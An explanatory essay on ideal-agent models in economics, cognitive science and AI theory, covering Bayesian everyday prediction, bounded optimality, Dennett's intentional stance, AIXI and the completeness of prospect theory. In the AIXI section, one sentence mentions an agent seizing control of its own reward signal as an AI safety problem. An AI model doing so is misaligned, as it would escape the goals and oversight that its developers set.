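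The model is a very poor approximation of the used-car market, since people buy millions of used cars every year, but it is a very useful analogy. It suggests why sellers offer guarantees and why a car loses value as soon as its first owner drives it away. Economists have recognised the same pattern in health insurance, where the people keenest to buy are often those who expect to be ill. The market in the model collapses only if buyers understand what an owner's willingness to sell implies, so they have to be ideal reasoners at least about that.

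This view fits what economists do better than Friedman's does, but it makes models harder to test. Friedman wanted economists to specify where a theory works, so that a wrong prediction would count against it. If Akerlof's model fails to match a market, we can only conclude that the two were not alike in the relevant way, and the model doesn't specify in advance which similarities are relevant. Schlicht finds the same weakness in a much older defence by Carl Menger, who held that testing pure economics against experience was like correcting geometry by measuring real objects. Schlicht observes that a model treated this way can turn out to be irrelevant but not wrong.

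We also lose numerical estimates if we rely on analogy. An analogy may persuade a government that a sugar tax will reduce sales, but to estimate whether sales will fall by 2% or 20%, the government needs a model with measured errors.

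## Why do psychologists, philosophers and AI theorists use ideal agents?

Economists can hope that individual mistakes cancel out in a market, but psychologists study the individuals, mistakes included, so they need another reason to start with an agent that never errs. Their usual reason is that it is hard to work out how something operates without knowing what it is for.

### The problem before the mechanism

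In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and what the correct solution would be, the algorithmic level describes the steps it goes through, and the implementation level describes the hardware that carries them out. For a pocket calculator, these are arithmetic, a procedure for carrying digits, and a circuit. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, doubt that anyone could make sense of a calculator without knowing that it does arithmetic. They also repeat Marr's comparison with birds, in which aerodynamics explains what a wing has to achieve but not which bones and muscles achieve it.

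The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a research method in 1990 and called it rational analysis:

- Specify what the person is trying to achieve.
- Describe the environment she has to achieve it in.
- Assume as little as possible about the limits of her mind.
- Derive the best behaviour.
- Compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two don't match.

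Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting in 1991. They supposed that memory should make the facts we are most likely to need easy to recall, and asked how quickly the need for a fact declines. In *New York Times* headlines, the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. The probability fell steeply at first and then more slowly, much as people's recall does in laboratory experiments. Forgetting may therefore be a sensible way to organise memory, and not simply a defect.

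The method has also changed how psychologists see some famous errors. In Peter Wason's task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many choose A and 4. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reinterpreted this choice in 1994 as a good way of looking for information. Their argument assumes that the things a rule mentions are usually rare. Turning over the 4 is like testing whether a rare berry causes a rash by asking people with the rash what they ate, which works better than questioning the many people without one.

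### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, used an ideal agent to study guesses that people often make, such as how long a man of a certain age will live, or how much a film that has taken $40 million so far will take altogether. In each case we know the amount so far, *t*, and have to guess the total.

The ideal agent uses Bayes' rule, which here comes to

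P(total | *t*) ∝ P(total) / total, for totals of at least *t*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(total) is the prior. We divide by the total because we assume we are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. If he lives to 90, the chance of meeting him in any particular year is 1/90. The agent guesses the median, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below the guess.

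This rule needs a prior to produce a number. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took most of their priors from public data, including life tables, the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 126 pharaohs' reigns. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With those figures, the rule predicts that a man of 18 will live to about 71, a man of 75 to about 85 and a man of 96 to about 101.

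Film takings follow a power law, in which the probability of a total is proportional to total^(−γ). Most films take fairly little and a few take a fortune. After a film has taken *t*, the chance that its total will exceed *x* is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median:

x = 2^(1/γ) × t

The best guess is therefore always the same multiple of the takings so far. For the films in the data, γ is about 1.7, so the multiple is about 1.5. Pharaohs' reigns follow a third shape, the Erlang distribution, in which very long reigns are extremely rare. The best guess is then *t* plus a constant of about 6.5 years.

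| Quantity | Prior | Best guess when *t* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Man's lifespan, in years | Bell curve | 71 |
| Film's takings, in millions of dollars | Power law | 15 |
| Pharaoh's reign, in years | Erlang | 16.5 |

Using the wrong prior gives absurd results. Applied to human lifespans with the prior for films, the rule would predict that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and that her grandfather of 75 will live to 112.

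Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 350 undergraduates to answer such questions by intuition, without complicated calculations. The median answers for lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and US representatives' terms were indistinguishable from the ideal agent's. Those for cake baking times were close, even though these times follow an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had not adjusted the ideal agent to fit any of these answers. The results also count against modelling people as an agent that uses one standard "uninformative" prior for everything. That agent doubles whatever number it is given, so it would expect the grandfather to live to 150.

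### Priors that fit anything

The students' guesses for the pharaohs' reigns were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. A prior based on that answer adds about 12.4 years to the reign so far instead of 6.5, so the predicted total for a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years is 23.4 years instead of 17.5. The guesses fitted this prior well. A mistaken prior is a reasonable explanation for the high guesses, because the evidence for it came from a separate question.

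Griffiths and Tenenbaum treated telephone waiting times differently. Nobody was sure how these are distributed, so they worked backwards from the students' answers and found that a power law with a γ of 2.43 fitted best. This corresponds to multiplying the wait so far by about 1.33 to predict the total wait. If the students had doubled the wait so far, a γ of 1 would have fitted, and if they had tripled it, a γ of 0.63. We may be able to learn from the answers what the students believed about queues, but we can't also use them to show that the students reasoned well from those beliefs.

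Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that this kind of freedom is common. A modeller can alter the prior, the utility function, or the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis until the model matches the data. They think that if the data had been different, someone would have built a different Bayesian model and still concluded that people are close to optimal. They add that modellers seldom compare their models with simpler rivals, which matters because any theory on which people are fairly good at a task will make predictions similar to those of an ideal agent. Matt Jones and Bradley Love similarly complained in 2011 that some Bayesian modellers paid too little attention to how the mind works.

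People can also be poor at using priors they are given. In an example from Bowers and Davis, 0.5% of patients have a cancer, and a blood test detects it in 99.5% of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 1% of those who do not. After a positive result, the probability of cancer is 0.004975 / (0.004975 + 0.00995), or about 33%. They cite a study in which only 22% of general practitioners correctly estimated a probability of this kind, even though the researchers had recruited them on courses in evidence-based medicine. The draft *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises a worry about "task selection", since a theory will look better if researchers mostly report the tasks that suit it. Marcus and Davis (2013) also question whether the mind is a near-optimal engine of inference.

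Griffiths and colleagues reply that Bayesian modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. The modellers derive an optimal solution because, if people's behaviour matches it, the match may explain why they behave that way. Griffiths and colleagues accept that the Bayesian framework can't be tested in the way that a particular model with a particular prior can. Scientists judge the framework, like the germ theory of disease, by whether it leads to good models. They also argue that other kinds of psychological model have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to state theirs.

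Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, researchers do treat a successful model as evidence of optimality. The abstract of the 2006 study supports them, because it describes everyday judgements as following "optimal statistical principles". But the study also shows that their main objection can be met by measuring the prior before looking at the answers. Its film results are better evidence than its waiting-time results because the film model could have failed.

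A match between median answers doesn't show that each student knew the whole distribution. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei suggested in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* that the accuracy came mainly from combining many people's answers. They simulated students who each remembered only a couple of examples, such as two films, and found that the group could still do about as well as the real one. A crowd of people with two examples each can therefore look the same, at the computational level, as a crowd of perfect statisticians. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reported five more experiments, in *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference*, on how people combine what they already know with new observations.

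### What thinking costs

Remembering only a few examples might even be the best policy if remembering takes effort. Suppose one of two answers is right, and a person's evidence gives the first a probability of 0.7. An ideal agent always chooses the first and is right 70% of the time. Someone else might remember a single example, which favours the first answer 70% of the time, and choose the answer it favours. She would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If she remembered three examples and followed the majority, she would be right about 61% of the time.

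If a right answer is worth $1, one sample gains her 8 cents compared with guessing at random. Two extra samples gain her about 3.4 cents more, so they are worth taking only if each costs less than about 1.7 cents. If a sample costs 5 cents, she should take one and stop, even though she will then pick the less likely answer 30% of the time.

People often choose options in proportion to their probabilities, which psychologists call probability matching. This looks irrational if thinking takes no effort. Griffiths and colleagues report that the spread of answers in the 2006 study resembled the ideal agent's probabilities, as it would if each student had sampled from them. They cite work by Edward Vul and others showing that deciding from a single sample can be reasonable when a right answer brings little benefit compared with the effort of sampling. This account predicts that people will choose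 the most likely answer more often as the stakes rise.

Falk Lieder and Griffiths gave this approach a general form in 2020 under the name resource-rational analysis. The researcher still starts from a problem and its ideal solution, but then lists the procedures a mind could plausibly use, assigns each a cost, and looks for the one with the best results after subtracting the cost. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had proposed a different measure in 2013, in a theory that *From AGI to ASI* lists among the alternatives to AIXI. They measure the cost of a decision by how far it moves the agent away from its default probabilities of choosing each action:

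expected utility − (1/β) × information needed to depart from the default

A large β means a small penalty for thinking. If two actions have utilities of 1 and 0 and the agent would choose each equally often by default, it chooses the better one with probability e^β / (1 + e^β). This is 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5. As β increases without limit, the agent approaches an ideal one.

These theories explain some mistakes that an ideal agent would never make, but a modeller can also adjust how much effort thinking is assumed to take, so the objection about priors applies here too. A researcher can answer it in the same way, by measuring that effort separately, for instance from how long each step takes.

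### The intentional stance

Psychologists work out a standard of rationality and then compare people with it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we rely on such a standard whenever we explain someone's behaviour by what she believes and wants. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it works as its maker intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

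Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human movements by calculating the path of every particle. In his example, a woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. Someone who overhears the call can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martians could make the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and the eavesdropper's success would look miraculous to them. Dennett thought they would be missing something real, because the husband could take any of several routes and countless arrangements of particles would lead to the same result.

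We could also describe a lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to stay there. The description fits, but as with Shah's twitching robot, it adds nothing, because it predicts only that the lectern won't move, which we already knew.

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett explained when the description does add something. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The description may contain errors, as long as it and the corrections together are still shorter than the list.

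Suppose we know the forecast for each of 1,000 mornings and want to record on which ones a real walker took her umbrella. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. We could instead use a 100-bit program that predicts her choices on the assumption that she wants to stay dry and trusts the forecast. If the program is wrong on 50 mornings, specifying those mornings takes about 290 bits, so the whole record takes about 390. If it is wrong on 300 mornings, the corrections take nearly 890 bits, and treating her as rational saves almost nothing. We might then do better from the design stance, perhaps by supposing that she takes the umbrella whenever it is hanging by the door.

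Several patterns can be equally good. A 245-bit program might allow for the days when she cycles and be wrong on only 20 mornings. Correcting those errors would take about 150 bits, so the total would again be about 390. Dennett thought that one observer could reasonably choose the simpler pattern with more errors and another the more detailed one. He also thought there need be no further fact about which of them had found her true beliefs. How many errors are acceptable depends on how much time the observer has and how serious a mistake would be.

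Some philosophers object that this makes beliefs depend on whoever is looking. Dennett answered that the pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. He seems right about the saving in bits, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that compression doesn't determine which goals to attribute. A chess player's good moves could also be explained by supposing that she wants to lose and always chooses badly. Someone taking the intentional stance can rule this out only by assuming from the start that she is rational.

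### The perfect rolling sphere

AI theorists want to build agents as well as explain them, and some argue for first working out what to do with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky uses the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside, partly because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow from one another with certainty. Poe was right that someone was inside, but Shannon's description of minimax shows that a machine could in principle play chess, even though no computer could run the procedure to the end of the game. Yudkowsky concludes that if we couldn't write a program to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand the problem.

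An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared, calls AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". Physics students learn how a perfect sphere rolls before they study dented ones. The entry argues that AIXI is similar: it is unrealistic, but we can't understand more complicated agents until we can picture it. The entry also uses AIXI to illustrate several problems in AI safety, such as an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal.

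AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power, also helps to separate problems that such power would make simple from those that are complicated in their structure, according to the AIXI page on GreaterWrong. AIXI could play perfect chess if it knew the rules. But it has no model of itself as a physical object that could break or develop a bug, and faster computers alone wouldn't fix that.

According to the same page, AIXI is valuable because it is fully specified: "either some feature of AIXI follows from the equations or it does not". Hutter similarly argues that a question about AIXI, such as whether it would harm people, has a definite answer once it is expressed mathematically, and that a proof might settle it. He compares the theory to the formal definitions of number, temperature and infinity, which he thinks advanced their fields, and calls AIXI a "gold standard" for practical programs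 to aim at.

This precision allowed Leike and Hutter to find an error in Hutter's earlier argument that AIXI's actions were limit-computable. Such an error would be much harder to pin down in a loose description of a clever machine. Still, a claim has a definite answer only after someone has chosen the universal machine and the other settings, and many of the questions that people care about, including the one about harm, have not yet been stated mathematically.

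The comparison with the sphere has the weakness that Simon found in Friedman's use of falling bodies. Physicists can calculate how friction and dents change the way a ball rolls, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AIXI's behaviour changes as its computing power falls from infinity to that of a real machine.

### The far end of the scale

*From AGI to ASI*, by Hutter, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, makes extensive use of AIXI. It considers how AI might develop after AGI, which it defines as AI that roughly matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. The next stage is artificial superintelligence, or ASI. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the far end of the scale, as the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence.

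We can estimate what an ASI would be like by extrapolating from current trends, but an ASI might not resemble today's systems. Another way is to start from AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence, and reason down. Legg–Hutter intelligence is a continuous scale, so the paper can also discuss movement along it without fixing the scores at which AGI and ASI begin.

AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart is a language model's design and training procedure, not the trained model. Alternatively, we could give AIXI the same training data and then compare it with the trained model. A specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but according to the paper, AIXI should eventually win as the tests cover more tasks.

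The paper also uses AIXI to interpret current AI. Developers train language models by penalising them more the less probability they assigned to each next piece of text. That penalty is the number of bits the model would need to compress the text, so training resembles a limited search for the short programs that Solomonoff's predictor relies on. AIXI combines such a predictor with planning, and developers now add search and planning to language models. The paper takes this as some support for the view that present methods could achieve a great deal, but calls the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and notes that today's models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

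It lists several shortcomings of the theory:

- AIXI is not computable, and modern AI has not developed mainly out of the theory. The paper compares this to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for a modern engine.
- Simple approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.
- AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself and other agents like it, although Meulemans and colleagues have since extended the theory to include them.
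- Average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours.
- The choice of universal machine may matter in practice. The suggested remedy is to train on as much interesting data as possible.

The last two points are more serious than their late place in the discussion suggests. A badly chosen machine can make AIXI do nothing for its entire life, so the top of the scale means little without a sensible choice of machine. An upper limit also tells us little about particular abilities. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell from the known limits on any intelligent system whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing.

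### The best program for a limited machine

An upper limit on performance can still mislead designers who use it as a template. Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a perfectly rational agent cannot exist except in trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A chess program that runs minimax to the end of every game would find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time under tournament rules.

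One response is to have the agent decide which calculations are worth doing before it does them. I. J. Good proposed this kind of rationality in 1971. However, these decisions also take time, and deciding how best to think about a problem is often harder than the problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore move the choice from the agent to its designer. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = arg max_l V(l, M, E)

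where V(l, M, E) is the value of what happens when machine *M* runs program *l* in environments *E*. The maximum covers only programs that *M* can run, and the score takes account of every delay. Nothing requires the best program to calculate expected utilities or to look like an ideal agent in any other way.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision rules. Each takes a certain time to run and recommends an action of a certain quality. A deadline arrives at some moment between 0 and 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the agent earns nothing if its rule hasn't finished by then. Using each rule alone gives these scores:

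| Quality of action | Running time | Average score | Average score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 |

An agent that could think instantly would always take the action worth 0.7. On the slower machine, replacing the middle rule with the best one brings the design closer to that ideal but lowers the average score from 0.25 to 0.21. On the faster machine, the same change raises the score. So we can't tell whether a more accurate rule makes a better agent without knowing the machine and the deadlines.

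They also simulated a machine that sorts letters by reading the addresses. It could use several neural networks, the slower ones being more accurate, and the next letter might arrive at any moment. When six letters arrived per minute, running a well-chosen sequence of networks, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, did about 7% better than the best single network. An agent with unlimited speed would not need the rough networks, but they helped this machine because they usually gave it some answer before the next letter arrived.

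Limited memory can lead agents to cooperate where ideal agents wouldn't. If two ideal players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, both defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning then applies to round 99 and to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman, which shows that near-complete cooperation can be an equilibrium when players have limited memory, and both players then do better than ideal ones would. In the simplest case, a player whose memory has fewer than 100 states can't count the rounds, so it can't plan to cooperate until the last one and then defect.

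None of this proves that studying ideal agents first is a mistake. Russell and Subramanian believe that simple designs which would eventually find the right answer may be poor starting points for finding the best limited program, but they call this belief "unproven". Chess partly supports both sides. Practical chess programs grew out of minimax, but they became strong by cutting the search short and estimating the value of positions, which a perfect player would not need to do.

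Bounded optimality is also easier to define than to achieve. Russell and Subramanian could construct the best programs for their mail sorter because this only required arranging a short list of rules. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^67,108,864 possible programs. At least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, but Russell and Subramanian could not yet say which.

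## How well do ideal-agent models predict what people do?

Ideal-agent models can be useful as standards or analogies even if they predict badly. But Friedman defended them by appealing to their predictions, which experimenters can test directly. Experimenters have most thoroughly tested the predictions about choices between lotteries.

In 2010, Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper published one of the most useful data sets. In it, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes each, half over gains and half over losses. The students gave 8,906 answers, each a certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student considered as good as the lottery.

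One lottery paid 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value, the average payout, was 19 francs. Einsiedler (2026) reports in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the students valued the lottery at 15.16 francs on average, with individual answers between 1 and 20.

### Expected utility, loosened to fit people

An expected utility maximiser can value this lottery at less than 19 francs if each extra franc matters less to her than the one before. A common additional assumption is that *z* francs have a utility of z^α, with α between 0 and 1. Her certainty equivalent for a chance *p* of winning 20 francs is then 20 × p^(1/α). This equals 15.16 francs if α is about 0.19, but she would then value a 5% chance of 20 francs at a few millionths of a franc. People who buy lottery tickets value small chances of winning more than that.

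Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. It is expected utility theory loosened in two ways to fit people. Utility attaches to gains and losses from where someone stands now, and not to her total wealth. She also weights outcomes by a distorted version *w* of their probabilities. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability *p* and a smaller gain z₂ otherwise, the certainty equivalent *c* satisfies

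v(c) = w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

where v(z) = z^α and w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The parameter γ determines how strongly the weights respond to probability, and δ raises or lowers them all. If γ and δ are both 1, then w(p) = p and the model reduces to expected utility. If α is also 1, it reduces to expected value.

With α = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, for example, a probability of 95% counts as 78% and one of 5% counts as 16%. The lottery above is then worth 15.5 francs, close to the students' average, while a 5% chance of 20 francs is worth 3.1 francs, about three times its expected value. The same person can therefore be cautious about a likely gain and willing to gamble on an unlikely one, and explaining this doesn't require the oddly bent utility curve that Friedman and Savage drew.

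### Completeness

*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) tested prospect theory on all 50 lotteries. The researchers divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part after fitting the theory to the other nine. The mean squared error was 68.43, against 103.81 for a naive rule that always predicts the expected value. A typical miss was about 8.3 francs instead of 10.2, which seems a small improvement.

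However, the students disagreed with one another about the same lottery, so no rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities could have predicted every answer. To find out how well such a rule could do, Fudenberg and colleagues made a lookup table that simply records the average answer to each lottery. With 179 answers per lottery, its predictions are close to the best possible, and its error was 65.58. They define a model's completeness as its gain over the naive guess divided by the table's gain:

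completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − table's error)

For prospect theory this is 35.38 / 38.23, or 92%. (This has nothing to do with completeness in preference theory, the ability to rank any two options.)

We can't judge how well a model predicts from the size of its error alone, because a better model may or may not be able to reduce that error. Suppose a shop offers loans with neither, either or both of two attractive features, all equally often. A model predicts that nobody accepts a loan with neither feature, half of customers accept one with a single feature, and everyone accepts one with both. If those rates are correct, the model's mean squared error is 0.125 and no other model could do better. If instead 10% accept a loan with only the first feature and 90% accept one with only the second, the error is still 0.125, but a model that distinguished the features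 could reduce it to 0.045.

Completeness also depends on what the researchers measure. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few lotteries and predicted their answers to the others. A separate table for each group had an error of only 55.45. Prospect theory fitted separately to each group had an error of 57.14, so it was 96% complete by this stricter standard. Researchers still had a good deal to learn about how the students differed, but very little about how the average student in a group responded to prizes and probabilities.

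### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it would fit almost any data. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (January 2026), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang separate these explanations by fitting models to made-up data. A model's restrictiveness is its average error on these data, with the best-fitting parameters for each dataset, divided by the naive rule's average error. A score of 0 means the model can fit all the made-up data, and 1 means it fits them no better than the naive rule.

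Selten's older measure, which economists used to score the Spanish households, counts only the data that a theory fits exactly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show why this can mislead. Suppose we observe two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second number to be higher than the first. Another divides all possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only those on black squares. Each theory fits half of the possible pairs exactly. But every pair is on or very close to a black square, so the second theory has a restrictiveness of only about 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first.

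The test for the 25 lotteries over gains used 1,000 generated sets of reasonable answers. Each certainty equivalent had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or a better chance of the larger one had to be worth more. Prospect theory was 95% complete on the students' real answers, but it was also about 72% complete on the generated ones, which gives it a restrictiveness of only 0.28.

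It may seem surprising that three parameters can do this. We can see why by rewriting the probability weights as odds:

w/(1 − w) = δ × (p/(1 − p))^γ

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope γ and a height set by δ, so it can be made to pass through any two points. Suppose someone values a 5% chance of 20 francs at 3 francs and a 95% chance at 15. With α = 1, the formula matches both answers if γ is 0.48 and δ is 0.73. It then predicts 8.4 francs for a 50% chance. The person's real answer might differ, but a reasonable answer must lie between 3 and 15, so the formula can't be wrong by more than 6.6 francs. Changing α allows a further adjustment for lotteries where the smaller prize isn't zero.

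The formula is less flexible when lotteries have more outcomes, because the same two curves have to account for many more combinations. Its restrictiveness rises to 0.57 on a set of lotteries with three outcomes and 0.83 on a set with six. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to flexibility. Adding γ makes the model much more complete and only slightly less restrictive, while adding δ makes it only slightly more complete and much less restrictive.

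### How expected utility scores

A 2020 draft of the same paper, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, includes scores for expected utility with α as its only parameter. On the lotteries over gains, it was 18% complete and had a restrictiveness of 0.81. Full prospect theory was 95% complete with a restrictiveness of 0.29, and a version with distorted probabilities but no curved utility was 91% complete with a restrictiveness of 0.49. So expected utility with this utility function rules out many ways people could value lotteries, but it achieves only a small part of the possible improvement over expected value in predicting how they do.

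The draft treated the average utility itself as the predicted number of francs, instead of converting it back into a certainty equivalent. Einsiedler does convert it, and her errors are 98.19 for expected value, 89.31 for expected utility and 61.70 for the lookup table. With expected value as the baseline, as in the draft, expected utility would be about 24% complete. Her own completeness scores are higher because her baseline is a less accurate rule that guesses the midpoint between the two prizes. For a lottery with a 95% chance of 20 francs and otherwise nothing, it guesses 10 francs.

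She also questions the practice of fitting a theory to data before judging it. Someone predicting a new group's choices would have to choose the parameters beforehand, so she draws them at random, either from ranges that earlier studies suggest or evenly from everything the theory allows:

| Theory | Completeness when fitted | Parameters from earlier studies | Any allowed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
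| Expected value | 49% | no parameters | no parameters |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | −21% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% | −83% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 97% | 64% | −50% |

Disappointment aversion is expected utility plus a dislike of outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. The negative scores mean that a theory with parameters drawn from its whole range predicts worse than guessing the midpoint. Prospect theory keeps about two thirds of its score when its parameters are set to estimates from earlier studies. Those estimates also rule out most of the behaviour the formula could otherwise fit, so they are a large part of what makes the theory specific.

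These scores are for predicting the average student. Einsiedler finds that expected utility does worse at predicting an individual student's answers than a predictor that knows nothing about that student.

### First moves in games

In games, an ideal player has to predict other players as well. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a game in which two people each choose one of three options without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what a player earns, and the game is the same for both:

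| Own choice | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 63.3 |

Option 3 beats option 2 whatever the other player does, so an ideal player never chooses 2. If neither player chooses 2, option 1 always beats option 3. So two ideal players who know they are both ideal choose 1 and earn 40 each, although they would each earn 80 if they both chose 2.

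People facing a new game often don't reason that far. A "level-1" player assumes the other player chooses at random, and so picks the option with the highest average payoff, which here is 3. A level-2 player expects to meet a level-1 player, and so picks 1. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, assumes a mix of levels in the population and has one parameter for how sophisticated people are on average.

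Fudenberg and colleagues used this model to predict individual choices in several hundred games. It was 68% complete, with a 49% error rate, in games where no option is always worse than another. In games where one option has by far the best average payoff, it was 97% complete, with a 28% error rate. A table of the most common choice in each of these latter games was still wrong 27% of the time, so the model had almost no room to improve there.

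Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also set the models a harder task, which was to predict the share of people who choose each option. On this task, the cognitive hierarchy model was only 44% complete. A simpler model, in which everyone is at level 1 but makes mistakes, was 73% complete. In this model, people choose an option more often the higher its average payoff, and a single parameter sets how strongly differences in average payoff affect their choices. Adding higher levels to this model raised completeness by only 0.2 percentage points. All three models had a restrictiveness of at least 0.97. This makes the simple model's 73% more impressive, because the model would have fitted almost any other pattern of play poorly.

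When one option is best whatever the other player does, an ideal player always takes it, and people usually do too. Across such games, the median share of people who took it was 86%, and the lowest was 69%.

### Imitating a coin

Fudenberg and colleagues also studied people trying to imitate a fair coin. They collected 21,975 strings of eight made-up tosses from 471 people and tried to predict the last toss in each string from the first seven. An ideal imitator's tosses would be unpredictable, so the naive guess is that heads always has a probability of 0.5.

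Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos had proposed a formula in which people expect a run of heads to be followed by tails. It reduced the squared error only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.2492. But a table with an entry for every possible sequence of the first seven tosses only reduced it to 0.2441, so the formula was 14% complete, meaning that it achieved 14% of the table's reduction. An earlier formula by Rabin was 10% complete. A table that recorded only the number of heads in the first seven tosses was 59% complete, so even this crude summary captured a regularity that was largely missing from both formulas.

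### Allais's choices

Expected utility could score badly on the lotteries only because z^α is the wrong utility function. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais found choices that no utility function can explain. He first offered 100 million French francs for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then offered an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

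Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version used smaller sums, in Israeli pounds:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain (82% chose it) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 (17%) | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) |

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Preferring the safer option in the first choice means that U(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400), so 0.34 × U(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U(2,500). Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means the opposite. The first choice only adds a 66% chance of 2,400 to both options in the second, and under the independence axiom this can't reverse a preference. Yet 61% of the subjects chose the safer option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second.

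Prospect theory can explain these choices. With the parameters from the earlier example, a 99% chance is weighted as only 89%, so giving up certainty lowers a gamble's value a lot. The first gamble is worth about 2,170, less than the certain 2,400. In the second choice, 33% and 34% get almost the same weight, so the gamble with the larger prize is worth more, at 899 compared with 875.

### Rabin's calculation

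In 2000, Rabin raised a different problem for expected utility. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. If she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, and an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

To see why, let *r* be the utility she would lose with her last $100. Because she refuses the bet, gaining $110 is worth at most *r*. She would refuse the bet again after gaining that $110, so the next $110 is worth at most as much as the last $100 of the first gain, or 10/11 of *r*. Each further $110 is again worth at most 10/11 of the one before. These amounts shrink so quickly that an infinite fortune would add at most

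r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r

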